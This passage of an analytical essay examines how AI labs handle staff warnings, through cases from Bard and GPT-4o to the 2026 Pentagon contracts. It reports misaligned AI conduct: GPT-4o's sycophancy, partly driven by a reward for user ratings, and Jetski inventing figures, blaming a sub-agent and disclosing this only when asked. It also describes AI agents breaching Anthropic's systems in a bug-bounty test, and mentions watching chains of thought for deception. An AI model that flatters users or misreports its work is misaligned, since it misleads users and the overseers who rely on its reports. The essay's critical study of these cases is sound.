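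Growth alone supports part of this argument, as it did at Google. If each employee independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a given post, the chance that somebody leaks it is about 2.5% at a company of 250 people, 22% at 2,500 and 63% at 10,000. Each employee is also more likely to leak when reporters want the material more, so the risk rises further if the company becomes more famous as it grows.

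The argument applies best to a chief executive's opinions of his rivals. A note about overlap in a test set is less likely to interest a reporter and would do less damage to negotiations with a government. But an AI lab's private doubts about its own model can be very newsworthy, and a post like Ines's might make a headline if the model were famous enough.

The apology also weakens Amodei's case for being unfiltered. He had told Patel he wanted staff to be able to rely on what he said, but they had the post for six days before he said it did not reflect his considered views. A candid post written within hours of bad news shows colleagues a leader's feelings, but he needs more time to write one that tells them his considered views.

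Anthropic does not seem to have closed the notebooks after the leak. In an interview published a month later, Avasare described them as a normal part of work, though he may have recorded it before the leak.

### Leak controls and the Cathedral intrusion

Anthropic had other leaks that spring. *AI #162*, by the blogger thezvi, described a week in which outsiders learned of Mythos, an unreleased model that Anthropic believed to be much better at cyber operations, and obtained the source code of the company's programming tool, Claude Code. Such leaks give a lab a better reason for secrecy than embarrassment, because a detailed internal discussion of how a model finds security flaws could be useful to worried colleagues but could also help criminals if it leaked.

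A lab can respond to leaks by restricting who can read a channel, as OpenAI does with its separate workspaces, or by looking for the leakers, as Google reportedly did on Memegen. Both responses can discourage employees from seeking the documents they need from another team to check a safety concern. Software that can summarise a colleague's week could also help identify who sent a post to a reporter.

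Unlike trust, restricted channels do limit what an intruder can read. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post report, the agents used flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies had bought for administrative and sales work. They reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models.

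Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for security flaws. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they had first tried for several days to break into its own software and failed, and that they never reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access that day.

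Cathedral described this as a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the newspaper's invitation. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem, and that connecting outside software to internal systems is difficult for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

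The summary leaves out which Slack conversations the agents read and whether they came from open channels. A program connected to Slack with an ordinary employee's permissions can generally read whatever that employee can. At a company where everyone can read nearly everything, one badly secured tool may expose most of the internal debate. Avasare connects AI agents to his messages, meeting transcripts and charts, which shows why the number of such tools is growing.

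A lab could reduce this risk without closing the debate. It could use restricted documents for technical details that would help an attacker and keep the discussion of whether a test was sound in the open. Ines's finding, for example, could stay in the open without the test questions. Her colleague in another office would then need permission to count the overlap, which would slow the check but not prevent it. The lab could also give each outside tool access only to the channels it needs.

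### A resignation that colleagues agreed with

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in a series of public posts. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligent AI that could improve itself. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, quotes his view that the final stage of that race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Coxon also wrote that AI executives choose sensible phrases for the press but express fear in private.

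Coxon's colleagues largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also acknowledged that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to deal with the danger (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

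Coxon's evidence about Anthropic itself is limited. In *Scoop*, an Axios interview, he told Mills (2026) that he had been there for only four months and had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He had given up shares that would have vested two months later, so he had less reason than most former employees to flatter the company, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

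The episode fits Avasare's description of Anthropic fairly well. Avasare had told Rachitsky that staff believed in the dangers more strongly than the company said in public, and that the company sometimes softened its statements to avoid sounding extreme. Many of Coxon's colleagues were therefore probably already familiar with the fear he described. His posts, and the replies from people still working there, made it common knowledge outside the company.

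If so, Anthropic's open culture had let people voice a major safety doubt and find that others shared it, but had not settled what to do about it. Coxon thought that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary. Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing development, but wrote that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. Both men could read the same Slack and share much of the same fear, but they disagreed about the remedy and who should choose it.

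Coxon's phrase about a private company's Slack also points to a limit of internal openness. However open the discussion is, the customers and members of the public who would bear the harm have no accounts there. They depend on employees to represent them, or on someone outside the company with the authority to ask what the employees wrote.

### What would show that an open Slack surfaces safety doubts

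Slack keeps a searchable record, so a lab could start with known failures and look for earlier warnings. Coxon told Mills that recent cyber incidents at several labs had made the danger obvious. Each of those labs could search its channels for posts that questioned the set-up before the incident.

If a lab had 20 safety incidents in a year and found that someone had posted about the cause of 12 of them in advance, it should interview the people closest to the other eight. If the interviews showed that somebody had known about the problem in five of those cases and kept quiet, the lab would have a measure of how often people keep known problems to themselves. In the remaining three, nobody would have had a concern to post on a forum.

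Counting only incidents would understate the forum's value, because a warning that works leaves no incident to count. The lab would also need to sample doubts when people first post them and track what happens to each one. For every post, it could record whether anyone outside the poster's team added evidence, whether a person with authority replied, whether the doubt proved correct and whether anything changed. Evidence from outside the team matters most, since a private message to the manager would not have produced it.

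The number of false alarms also matters. If the 12 warnings were among 600 posts that expressed some doubt about safety, only 2% of such posts came before an incident. A busy manager could understandably miss them, and the lab would gain more from sorting its posts than from encouraging new ones.

A more direct test would be to plant mistakes. After warning staff that such exercises take place, a safety team could put a known error in several evaluation reports, share some in open channels and others in restricted ones, and time how long it took for someone to notice and for the report's owner to correct it. Companies already run similar drills with fake phishing emails. The test would miss doubts that are politically awkward to raise, because pointing out a wrong number in a table carries little risk. To find those, the lab could survey staff anonymously about whether they had a safety doubt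 in the past year that they decided not to post, and why.

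## Warnings about AI products raised in internal channels, 2022 to 2026

No AI lab is publicly known to have tested its own channels in this way. The evidence on how companies treat staff warnings comes from separate cases that became known through leaks, public failures and the press. Employees across Google could read colleagues' criticism of its chatbot Bard and, later, of its AI coding tools. At OpenAI, the best-known warnings came from small groups, and most staff probably never saw them.

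### Google's staff test Bard

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had no public chatbot. In December Google's leaders declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that, according to employees, the leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of products that Google called "experiments". The article draws on accounts from 18 current and former workers and on internal documents.

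That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored products on their readiness in several categories. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

Google then asked employees (about 80,000, according to Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat*) to try Bard before its release. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would have led to a crash, and a third wrote that its advice on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February 2023 an employee posted in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed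 the post, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

The testers' examples showed that Bard could give dangerous advice, but not how often it did. If each of the 80,000 testers had asked 10 questions, and only one answer in 1,000 was dangerous, they would still have had 800 dangerous answers to share. To judge the risk, Google's leaders needed to know how often Bard failed on a fixed set of questions, and how often rival chatbots failed on the same set. Some employees thought Google had checked Bard enough and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Others wanted to release new technology early because public feedback would improve it faster.

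At Google's all-hands on 2 March, leaders took a question that an employee had submitted through Dory. The employee wrote that language models "are not good at ensuring their text is fact-based", and asked why Google's first big use for them should be search, which is about finding true information. Jack Krawczyk, who led Bard, replied that "Bard is not search" but a creative companion, and added, "We can't stop users from trying to use it like search." CNBC heard the exchange on a recording of the meeting, as Mollman (2023) reports in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*.

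That addition conceded much of the employee's point, because the harm a chatbot does depends on how people use it, whatever its makers intended. Executives had repeatedly said the technology could become part of search. Several employees told CNBC that the inconsistent answers had left them more confused.

Bard also went through a formal review. In March, members of Gennai's team warned in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled them. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. In both accounts, the reviewers had no power to block the launch.

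Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. Fortune (2023) reported that Pichai told employees the company would learn from feedback and "keep iterating and improving". That day a security researcher asked Bard which side it took in the US government's antitrust case against Google, and its answer sided with the government.

The testers were right that Bard was unreliable. Their more serious fear was that people would come to harm by following its advice, but a month after the launch Bloomberg reported no case of this. Google had invited thousands of people to find faults, so the criticism may have contributed to the disclaimers. But nobody has traced any change to a specific post.

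Ethics staff told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for those of research papers, Google Cloud's deals and products, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Google had separated the teams building AI features, so ordinary employees struggled to understand the work as a whole. The curbs on mailing lists had also removed places where they used to voice doubts. One former employee said that managers discouraged them from working on fairness, and that asking to do so had affected their performance review.

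### Amazon's chatbot and the incident ticket

Amazon announced its workplace chatbot, Q, in late November 2023. Three days later, Platformer's *Amazon’s Q has ‘severe hallucinations’ and leaks confidential data in public preview* quoted leaked documents in which employees warned that Q was inventing answers and revealing confidential data, including the locations of data centres, internal discount programmes and unreleased features. According to Business Insider, one employee wrote in a company Slack channel that Q's bad legal advice could "potentially induce cardiac incidents in Legal".

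Someone also marked the problem "sev 2", a rating serious enough to page engineers at night and make them work through the weekend. Unlike a joke on Slack, the rating meant that people whose job was to respond had to handle the doubt under a set procedure. The number of colleagues who saw the rating or the joke is not public.

Amazon told Platformer that giving feedback through internal channels and tickets was "standard practice" and that it had found no security issue as a result of that feedback, Data Center Dynamics reported. Amazon denied that Q had leaked confidential information and said it would keep tuning the product before its general release.

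The two complaints may have had the same cause. A chatbot that invents facts can also invent a data centre's address or a secret discount, which looks like a leak to anyone who doesn't know the real one. A colleague who knew the real address or discount could have settled the matter in minutes. An open channel suits this kind of question well, but confirming a real address there would have spread the secret further.

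### OpenAI's testers and the flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company weighed an internal warning and made the wrong decision.

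Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and let a small number of users try it. The test results looked good, and the users liked the new version. Experienced model designers also talked to the model at length, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

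The users' approval was poor evidence because people often like flattery. OpenAI believed the training had the same flaw. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too "sycophantic" and warned against releasing it, but that managers put engagement figures first. Leaders would have found it harder to justify ignoring a warning about sycophancy than a feeling that something was off, because OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy.

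This discussion took place in a small group rather than an open forum. OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. If the testers had posted a few of the conversations that bothered them where those researchers could read them, someone might have identified the problem.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. It promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics looked good and the only evidence of a fault was a tester's judgement. That promise gave testers' warnings more formal weight than a larger audience would have.

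Withdrawing one update could not have solved the whole problem. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Sam Altman and other leaders had been receiving puzzling emails since March from people who believed the chatbot understood them as no person ever had.

### The debate over calling the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police. Leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

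On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. OpenAI then discovered she had opened a second account after the ban.

OpenAI's rule at the time for referring an account to the police required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Ann O'Leary, the company's head of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that reviewers had not identified planning that met this standard. O'Leary (2026) also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may plan an attack without telling a chatbot the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police.

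O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so it seems to have begun before the shooting. If so, reviewing borderline decisions made under the old rule might have brought up Van Rootselaar's account in time. She did not say whether anyone had done such a review.

The dozen employees were not using an open forum, and there were good reasons to keep the group small. They were reading the private conversations of a stranger who might only have been writing fiction. Showing these to thousands of colleagues would have invaded her privacy and probably added little, because the most useful missing evidence was outside the company. Local police had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A referral would have told the police, who knew about the guns, what she had written.

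The courts are now considering who made the decision. Seven victims' families sued OpenAI and Altman in April, the same month Altman apologised to the town for its "irreversible loss" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that another 30 people who had been at the school filed complaints in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them.

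Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no role. The plaintiffs make their claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they have grounds to suspect but cannot yet prove. The *Journal*'s sources support the narrower claim that some staff wanted to call the police and leaders refused.

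British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). On 3 December a federal judge ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December, except those about making weapons and explosives (*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, The Canadian Press, 2026). The conversations should help outsiders judge whether the worried employees had read her correctly, but only the messages from before the ban are relevant to that question. Messages from her second account may look like obvious warnings now, but the dozen employees could not have read them in June.

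### Grok and the staff of xAI

Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler on the social network X, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). xAI apologised on 12 July. *xAI Issues Public Apology After Grok's Antisemitic Meltdown* (Gadget Review) reported that the company blamed recent changes, including an instruction to reply to posts "just like a human".

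Little of what xAI's staff wrote to one another about this is public, and the episode is weak evidence about internal warnings. Leaders could learn how employees felt from the anger on Slack after the posts appeared, but it came too late to warn them of something anyone on X could read. An objection would have been useful before the new instructions took effect, when staff could have tried them on a few hostile prompts, but no solid account establishes that anyone objected then.

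Two months later xAI cut at least 500 jobs, mainly among the data annotators who label and grade training material for Grok. Its Slack shrank from more than 1,500 members to about 900 in four days, and workers lost access within half an hour of receiving notice, Business Insider reported. The cuts have no known connection with the July posts, but they removed many of the people who had spent their working days reading Grok's answers and could have told colleagues whether a fault had appeared before.

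### Memes about Google's coding tools

In 2026, Google employees joked on Memegen, the company's internal meme board, about how badly AI wrote code. A post on 14 May was about figures that the coding tool Jetski had invented and attributed to a "secondary sub-agent", another AI program working under it. A colleague commented, "Wow, it's learned to pass blame." That year, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was telling the public that AI generated 75% of the company's new code.

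The problem behind the joke was serious because Jetski disclosed the invention only when asked, and a busier employee might have sent the report to a manager without asking. Five days later, during Google's annual developer conference, another meme got more than 50 upvotes. It contrasted the AI on stage, which writes an operating system, with the AI at the author's desk, which "invents fake proto fields" (parts of a data format that do not exist). The two posts may have described the same fault.

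A Google employee told 404 Media that dozens of new anti-AI memes appeared every week, and put the year's total in the "high hundreds / thousands". The two estimates are consistent, since two dozen a week would make about 1,250 a year. 404 Media had seen dozens of the memes but could not confirm the total. The employee also said that the number jumped after product announcements and model updates, or when Jetski broke down. Google could use these jumps as an easy warning sign, although it would have to work out whether people were reacting to a broken tool or to a speech they disliked.

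Two engineers who spoke to 404 Media gave fuller criticism than the memes did. One said that AI had made code quick to write, so testing, build times and human review now caused the delays. He also described pressure to exaggerate how long a project would have taken without AI. The other said that Google had cancelled a testing project and moved the engineer to one about AI agents. A manager could investigate any of these claims, but the engineers made them anonymously to a reporter. They may have told their managers too.

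Google did not object to the jokes. "We encourage our engineers to vigorously test and critique our internal tools," a spokesperson said, adding that the company refined the tools in response and kept humans overseeing them. The statement included no example of a fault Google had fixed after a post and did not address Jetski's invented figures.

The welcome was probably sincere, partly because this kind of criticism does Google little harm. Google's own engineers use Jetski, and the company loses money when the tool wastes their time. With Bard, the people at risk were outside the company, and heeding the critics would have given ChatGPT a longer lead.

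### How the cases became known

Leaks or public failures brought these cases to light. The table leaves out Grok, for lack of a documented warning.

| Case | Where staff raised the doubt | Known audience | What the company did | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Message group, Dory and a risk review | Nearly 7,000 for one note | Launched it as an experiment | Leaked screenshots, a recording and interviews |
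| Amazon Q, 2023 | Slack channel and incident ticket | Unknown | Continued tuning it and denied a leak | Leaked documents |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Hands-on testing | A small group of testers | Launched it, then withdrew it within days | Public backlash and OpenAI's own account |
| Tumbler Ridge account, 2025 | Discussion among reviewers | About a dozen took part | Banned the account without telling the police | Press report after the shooting |
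| Jetski's figures, 2026 | Memegen | More than 400 upvotes | Welcomed criticism in general | Memes shown to a reporter |

Warnings that a company handles well rarely reach the news. In a hypothetical lab, staff post 300 correct warnings in a year, and leaders act on 270 and ignore 30. Reporters learn of 10 of the ignored warnings, because those end in harm or make someone angry enough to leak, but they learn of only one that leaders acted on. The public then knows of 11 warnings, 10 of them ignored, and concludes that the lab ignores about 90% of its staff's warnings, when it actually ignores 10%.

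The press is also more likely to report phrases like "worse than useless" and "cardiac incidents in Legal" than a careful note about overlap between a test and its training data. The known cases therefore probably make internal criticism look more sarcastic and less technical than it is.

Companies are not necessarily doing better than they appear to be. Some correct warnings go unheeded, but no leak or disaster makes them public. Some employees never raise their doubts because they expect no result, as Google's ethics staff had come to. Companies also choose which failures to explain. OpenAI explained the flattering update within days, after millions of people had been able to see the problem, but it explained the Tumbler Ridge decision only after the shooting.

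Even so, people inside Google and OpenAI saw problems coming with Bard, GPT-4o and Van Rootselaar's account, so neither company can say that nobody did. The size of the audience also made little visible difference. Neither the nearly 7,000 readers of the Bard warning nor the few testers who had concerns about the GPT-4o update could stop the release. In both cases leaders had the warning but gave more weight to something else, which was a competitor's lead at Google and users' approval at OpenAI.

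Five cases are too few to show how often leaders make that choice, or how often the people warning them are right. The police-alert debate is the hardest to judge, because people outside OpenAI know about it only because of the shooting. If reviewers had debated 500 accounts that year and only one of the users had gone on to kill, calling the police every time would have sent officers to 499 people who were not about to attack anyone. If they had debated only five accounts, the decision not to call the police would be much harder to defend. In her letter, O'Leary promised more transparency about OpenAI's reports to law enforcement, but figures on those reports would help only if they also covered the accounts that some employees had wanted to report and their leaders had not.

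## The Pentagon contracts of 2026 and the labs' internal forums

Bard, Amazon's Q and the flattering GPT-4o update had different faults, which makes it hard to compare how their makers treated the staff who noticed them. Over a few weeks in 2026, the Pentagon made the same demand of several AI labs, that they let the US military use their models for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's $200 million contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance and for autonomous weapons, which can attack a target without a human decision. The Pentagon gave the company until 5:01 pm on Friday 27 February to drop those limits. Anthropic replied that the technology was still unreliable for such uses and that the law had not kept up, according to a CNN report on KQ2. Defence officials said they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance but objected to a private company dictating how the government could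 use AI, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Anthropic refused, and the government moved to blacklist it. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced a deal that Friday, and Google signed one in late April.

Staff at the labs mostly argued about two issues at once. One was Anthropic's safety concern about reliability, which tests could at least partly settle. The other was the political question of who should decide how an army uses a tool.

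### OpenAI's staff hear of the deal hours beforehand

On the Thursday evening, Sam Altman wrote to OpenAI's staff that the company shared Anthropic's "red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons but would seek its own deal. He said he would meet the safety teams before deciding, and promised an all-hands meeting and office hours as soon as possible. The same day, employees of OpenAI and Google published a joint letter urging their leaders to resist the Pentagon's pressure. Nearly 100 OpenAI employees signed it, at most about 3% of a staff that had passed 3,000 the year before.

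Altman told staff at the all-hands on Friday afternoon that a deal was emerging. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) based its account on an attendee and a summary of the meeting. Altman said that OpenAI could build its own "safety stack" of layered technical and human controls, and that the government would not force a model to do something it refused to do. He said the government was also willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract. Staff heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal for leaders. Altman announced the agreement on X a few hours later.

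OpenAI's employees therefore learned the outline of the deal from their chief executive before the public did. But they had little time to object, and they had only a description of the contract, not its text.

OpenAI published part of the contract on Saturday. It allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and cited existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and weapons. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote on X that the extra restrictions were "window dressing". That evening Altman took questions from the public on X and admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed". Kahn (2026) thought in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that some of this effort was aimed at worried employees, which would mean that part of the company's internal argument was taking place in public.

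Much less is known about what staff wrote on Slack. Gold reports in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, called the internal discussion "overwhelming" and said he was proud to work where people could speak their minds. He had already posted publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it. An anonymous employee told Gold that many colleagues saw the need to support the government but felt that leaders had rushed a very important contract.

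On Monday Altman told staff in a memo, which he also made public, that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and that OpenAI was amending it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that the new wording barred the intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from companies, such as phone location records. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new wording a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

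Jasmine Wang, who works on safety at OpenAI, asked for independent lawyers to analyse the new wording. She then shared outside analyses that reached opposite conclusions. Some of her colleagues wanted a lawyer to read the whole contract and report back to concerned staff. This was sensible because OpenAI said government rules barred it from publishing the full text. Hundreds of employees could discuss the contract on Slack, but they could not learn what the unpublished clauses contained that way.

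At a second all-hands meeting, on Tuesday 3 March, Altman said that rushing the deal had been a mistake. He also told staff that they might think the recent strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela was bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to an ABC News report on The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

Altman was talking about OpenAI's influence over military operations, not about what employees could say to one another, though the remark sounds like an order to stop arguing when quoted alone. TelecomLive's *Sam Altman tells staff OpenAI has no say over Pentagon decisions*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that the Pentagon had agreed to listen to the company's expertise on how the technology could be applied but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas.

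That leaves room for safety doubts, at least in principle. An engineer who found that a model often misread satellite images would have the kind of expertise the Pentagon said it wanted. But if the model ran on a classified network, she might never learn that anyone was using it for that purpose. A source told Axios that OpenAI wanted some researchers to have security clearances so they could follow how the military used its models and advise on the risks. Those researchers could report a fault to the government, but they could hardly ask the rest of the company about it on Slack.

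### Google drops its weapons pledge

Google's staff had started arguing about military AI again a year earlier. After the protests over Project Maven, Google had promised in its AI principles not to pursue weapons or surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that promise on 4 February 2025, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

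Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He had sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 under an agreement that, by his account, ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. In 2018, DeepMind publicly pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. After the change, Hassabis said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner argues in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that this cannot be true, because Hassabis had just removed two prohibitions from the principles.

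Hassabis's defence was that Google had to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail, and that it still weighed each project's benefits against its harms. A company can drop a specific ban and keep the same values, but employees can check whether Google has broken a ban on weapons much more easily than whether it has weighed benefits and harms properly.

### Alex Turner's campaign inside DeepMind

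Alex Turner was a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026. On 26 February, the day before Anthropic's deadline, he posted in a DeepMind channel for current events after reading press reports that Google was close to accepting the Pentagon's terms. He argued that "lawful" uses could include mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, urged the industry to stand with Anthropic, and asked colleagues how they could make Google's principles hold under pressure.

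The post received more than 125 heart reactions. Turner understood that Google disapproved of employees organising through its large channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately. With help from friends, he collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division within a day or two. The petition asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose the deal.

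The reactions had served as a list of likely supporters, including people Turner may never have met. The list would have been just as useful to a manager looking for dissenters, so employees had to consider both uses when deciding whether to click the heart.

Turner did not expect the number of signatures to sway Google. He guessed that Pichai would not mind losing 100 research engineers but would worry about losing a few people who were very hard to replace. Dean was the obvious candidate, since he helped lead the Gemini AI project and had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. The petition was meant to assure him that he would have support.

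In March Dean and other researchers at Google and OpenAI signed a brief backing Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. *The New York Times* reported that the Google signatures added to some officials' worries about relying on the company, which had abandoned a military contract before. Turner had recruited Dean and several of the other signatories, so his campaign probably made the Pentagon a little warier. Turner also wanted Dean to threaten to resign, and infers from the final contract that Dean did not. Turner has kept the details of their lunch private, and Dean may have argued against the deal without leaving any record of it. Dean left Google in August and did not publicly link his departure to the contract.

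Meanwhile, senior managers kept telling Turner that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept the Pentagon's terms. He wrote and widely shared a memo predicting that the leaders would accept them, citing Google's government business and legal troubles. As far as he could tell, it persuaded none of the managers.

He also wrote a 25-page proposal in his own time, with contract wording and an oversight plan. Under his proposal, a seven-person review body, including two people from Google's cloud division, would advise on military contracts and could delay each one by up to 10 days. Pichai could overrule its advice, but Google would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all its AI staff. The body would have combined a formal route with some of the openness of a forum.

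On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said he would not hear back for months. Turner wrote again to the two senior staff and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They read his last message but did not reply.

Google may have had reasons not to adopt Turner's proposal, though they would not explain why nobody told him no. The Pentagon would almost certainly have rejected it, as Turner concedes, and lawyers rarely welcome contract terms from a research scientist in the middle of a negotiation. He also says there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about.

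On 27 April more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, they argued that Google could not know how the military was using its models on a classified network, and so could not prevent harmful uses. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. The Next Web reported that about a third of the early signatories asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation.

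Google signed the contract the same day. Turner learned of it at 11:45 pm from a group on Signal, a private messaging app, and says Google never announced the deal internally. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the closest thing to an answer was an internal memo about responsible AI and military partnerships, in which Google said it "proudly" worked with the military but did not explicitly acknowledge the contract. Some colleagues did not know about the protest letter either, though it eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures.

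Turner refused to speak to reporters throughout his campaign, even off the record. He relied almost entirely on internal posts, petitions and private messages, whereas the opponents of Maven had benefited from months of press coverage. His campaign is therefore a fairly good test of what internal argument can achieve without publicity, although the *Times* did report on his petition. He gained signatures, a meeting with the chief scientist and access to the head of DeepMind, but he could find no sign that the campaign had influenced the contract.

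### Google's case and the terms it accepted

Google called the contract an extension of an agreement it had made in November. Spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company was proud to be among the AI and cloud firms supporting national security. She added that Google remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

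The contract similarly states that Google's AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" those purposes. The Decoder reported that Bullock reads this phrase as a wish the Pentagon could ignore without breaching the contract. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful military decisions, and Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. OpenAI said it had kept full control over its own safety measures. On the published evidence, OpenAI's terms are stricter, but the company has released only part of its contract, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undermine the published ones.

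Google has also turned down military work this year. On 11 February, it told the Pentagon that it was withdrawing from a $100 million contest to build voice controls for drone swarms. It cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. Google's formal review process therefore seems to have stopped one project without a petition.

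The reviewers had an easier task in that case because the product's purpose was clear. Nobody at Google can list in advance the uses of a general-purpose model on a classified network. A researcher still at DeepMind told Nolan that the company had neither trained nor evaluated its models for such work, which he thought created huge risks. AI developers watch for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, and Turner has since said he doubts that the military will have people trained to do this. Staff could have asked Google about both points without taking any view on war. The public accounts of the internal debate cover the company's broken promises in much more depth than how anyone would monitor the model.

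### Resignations and a lifelong ban on criticism

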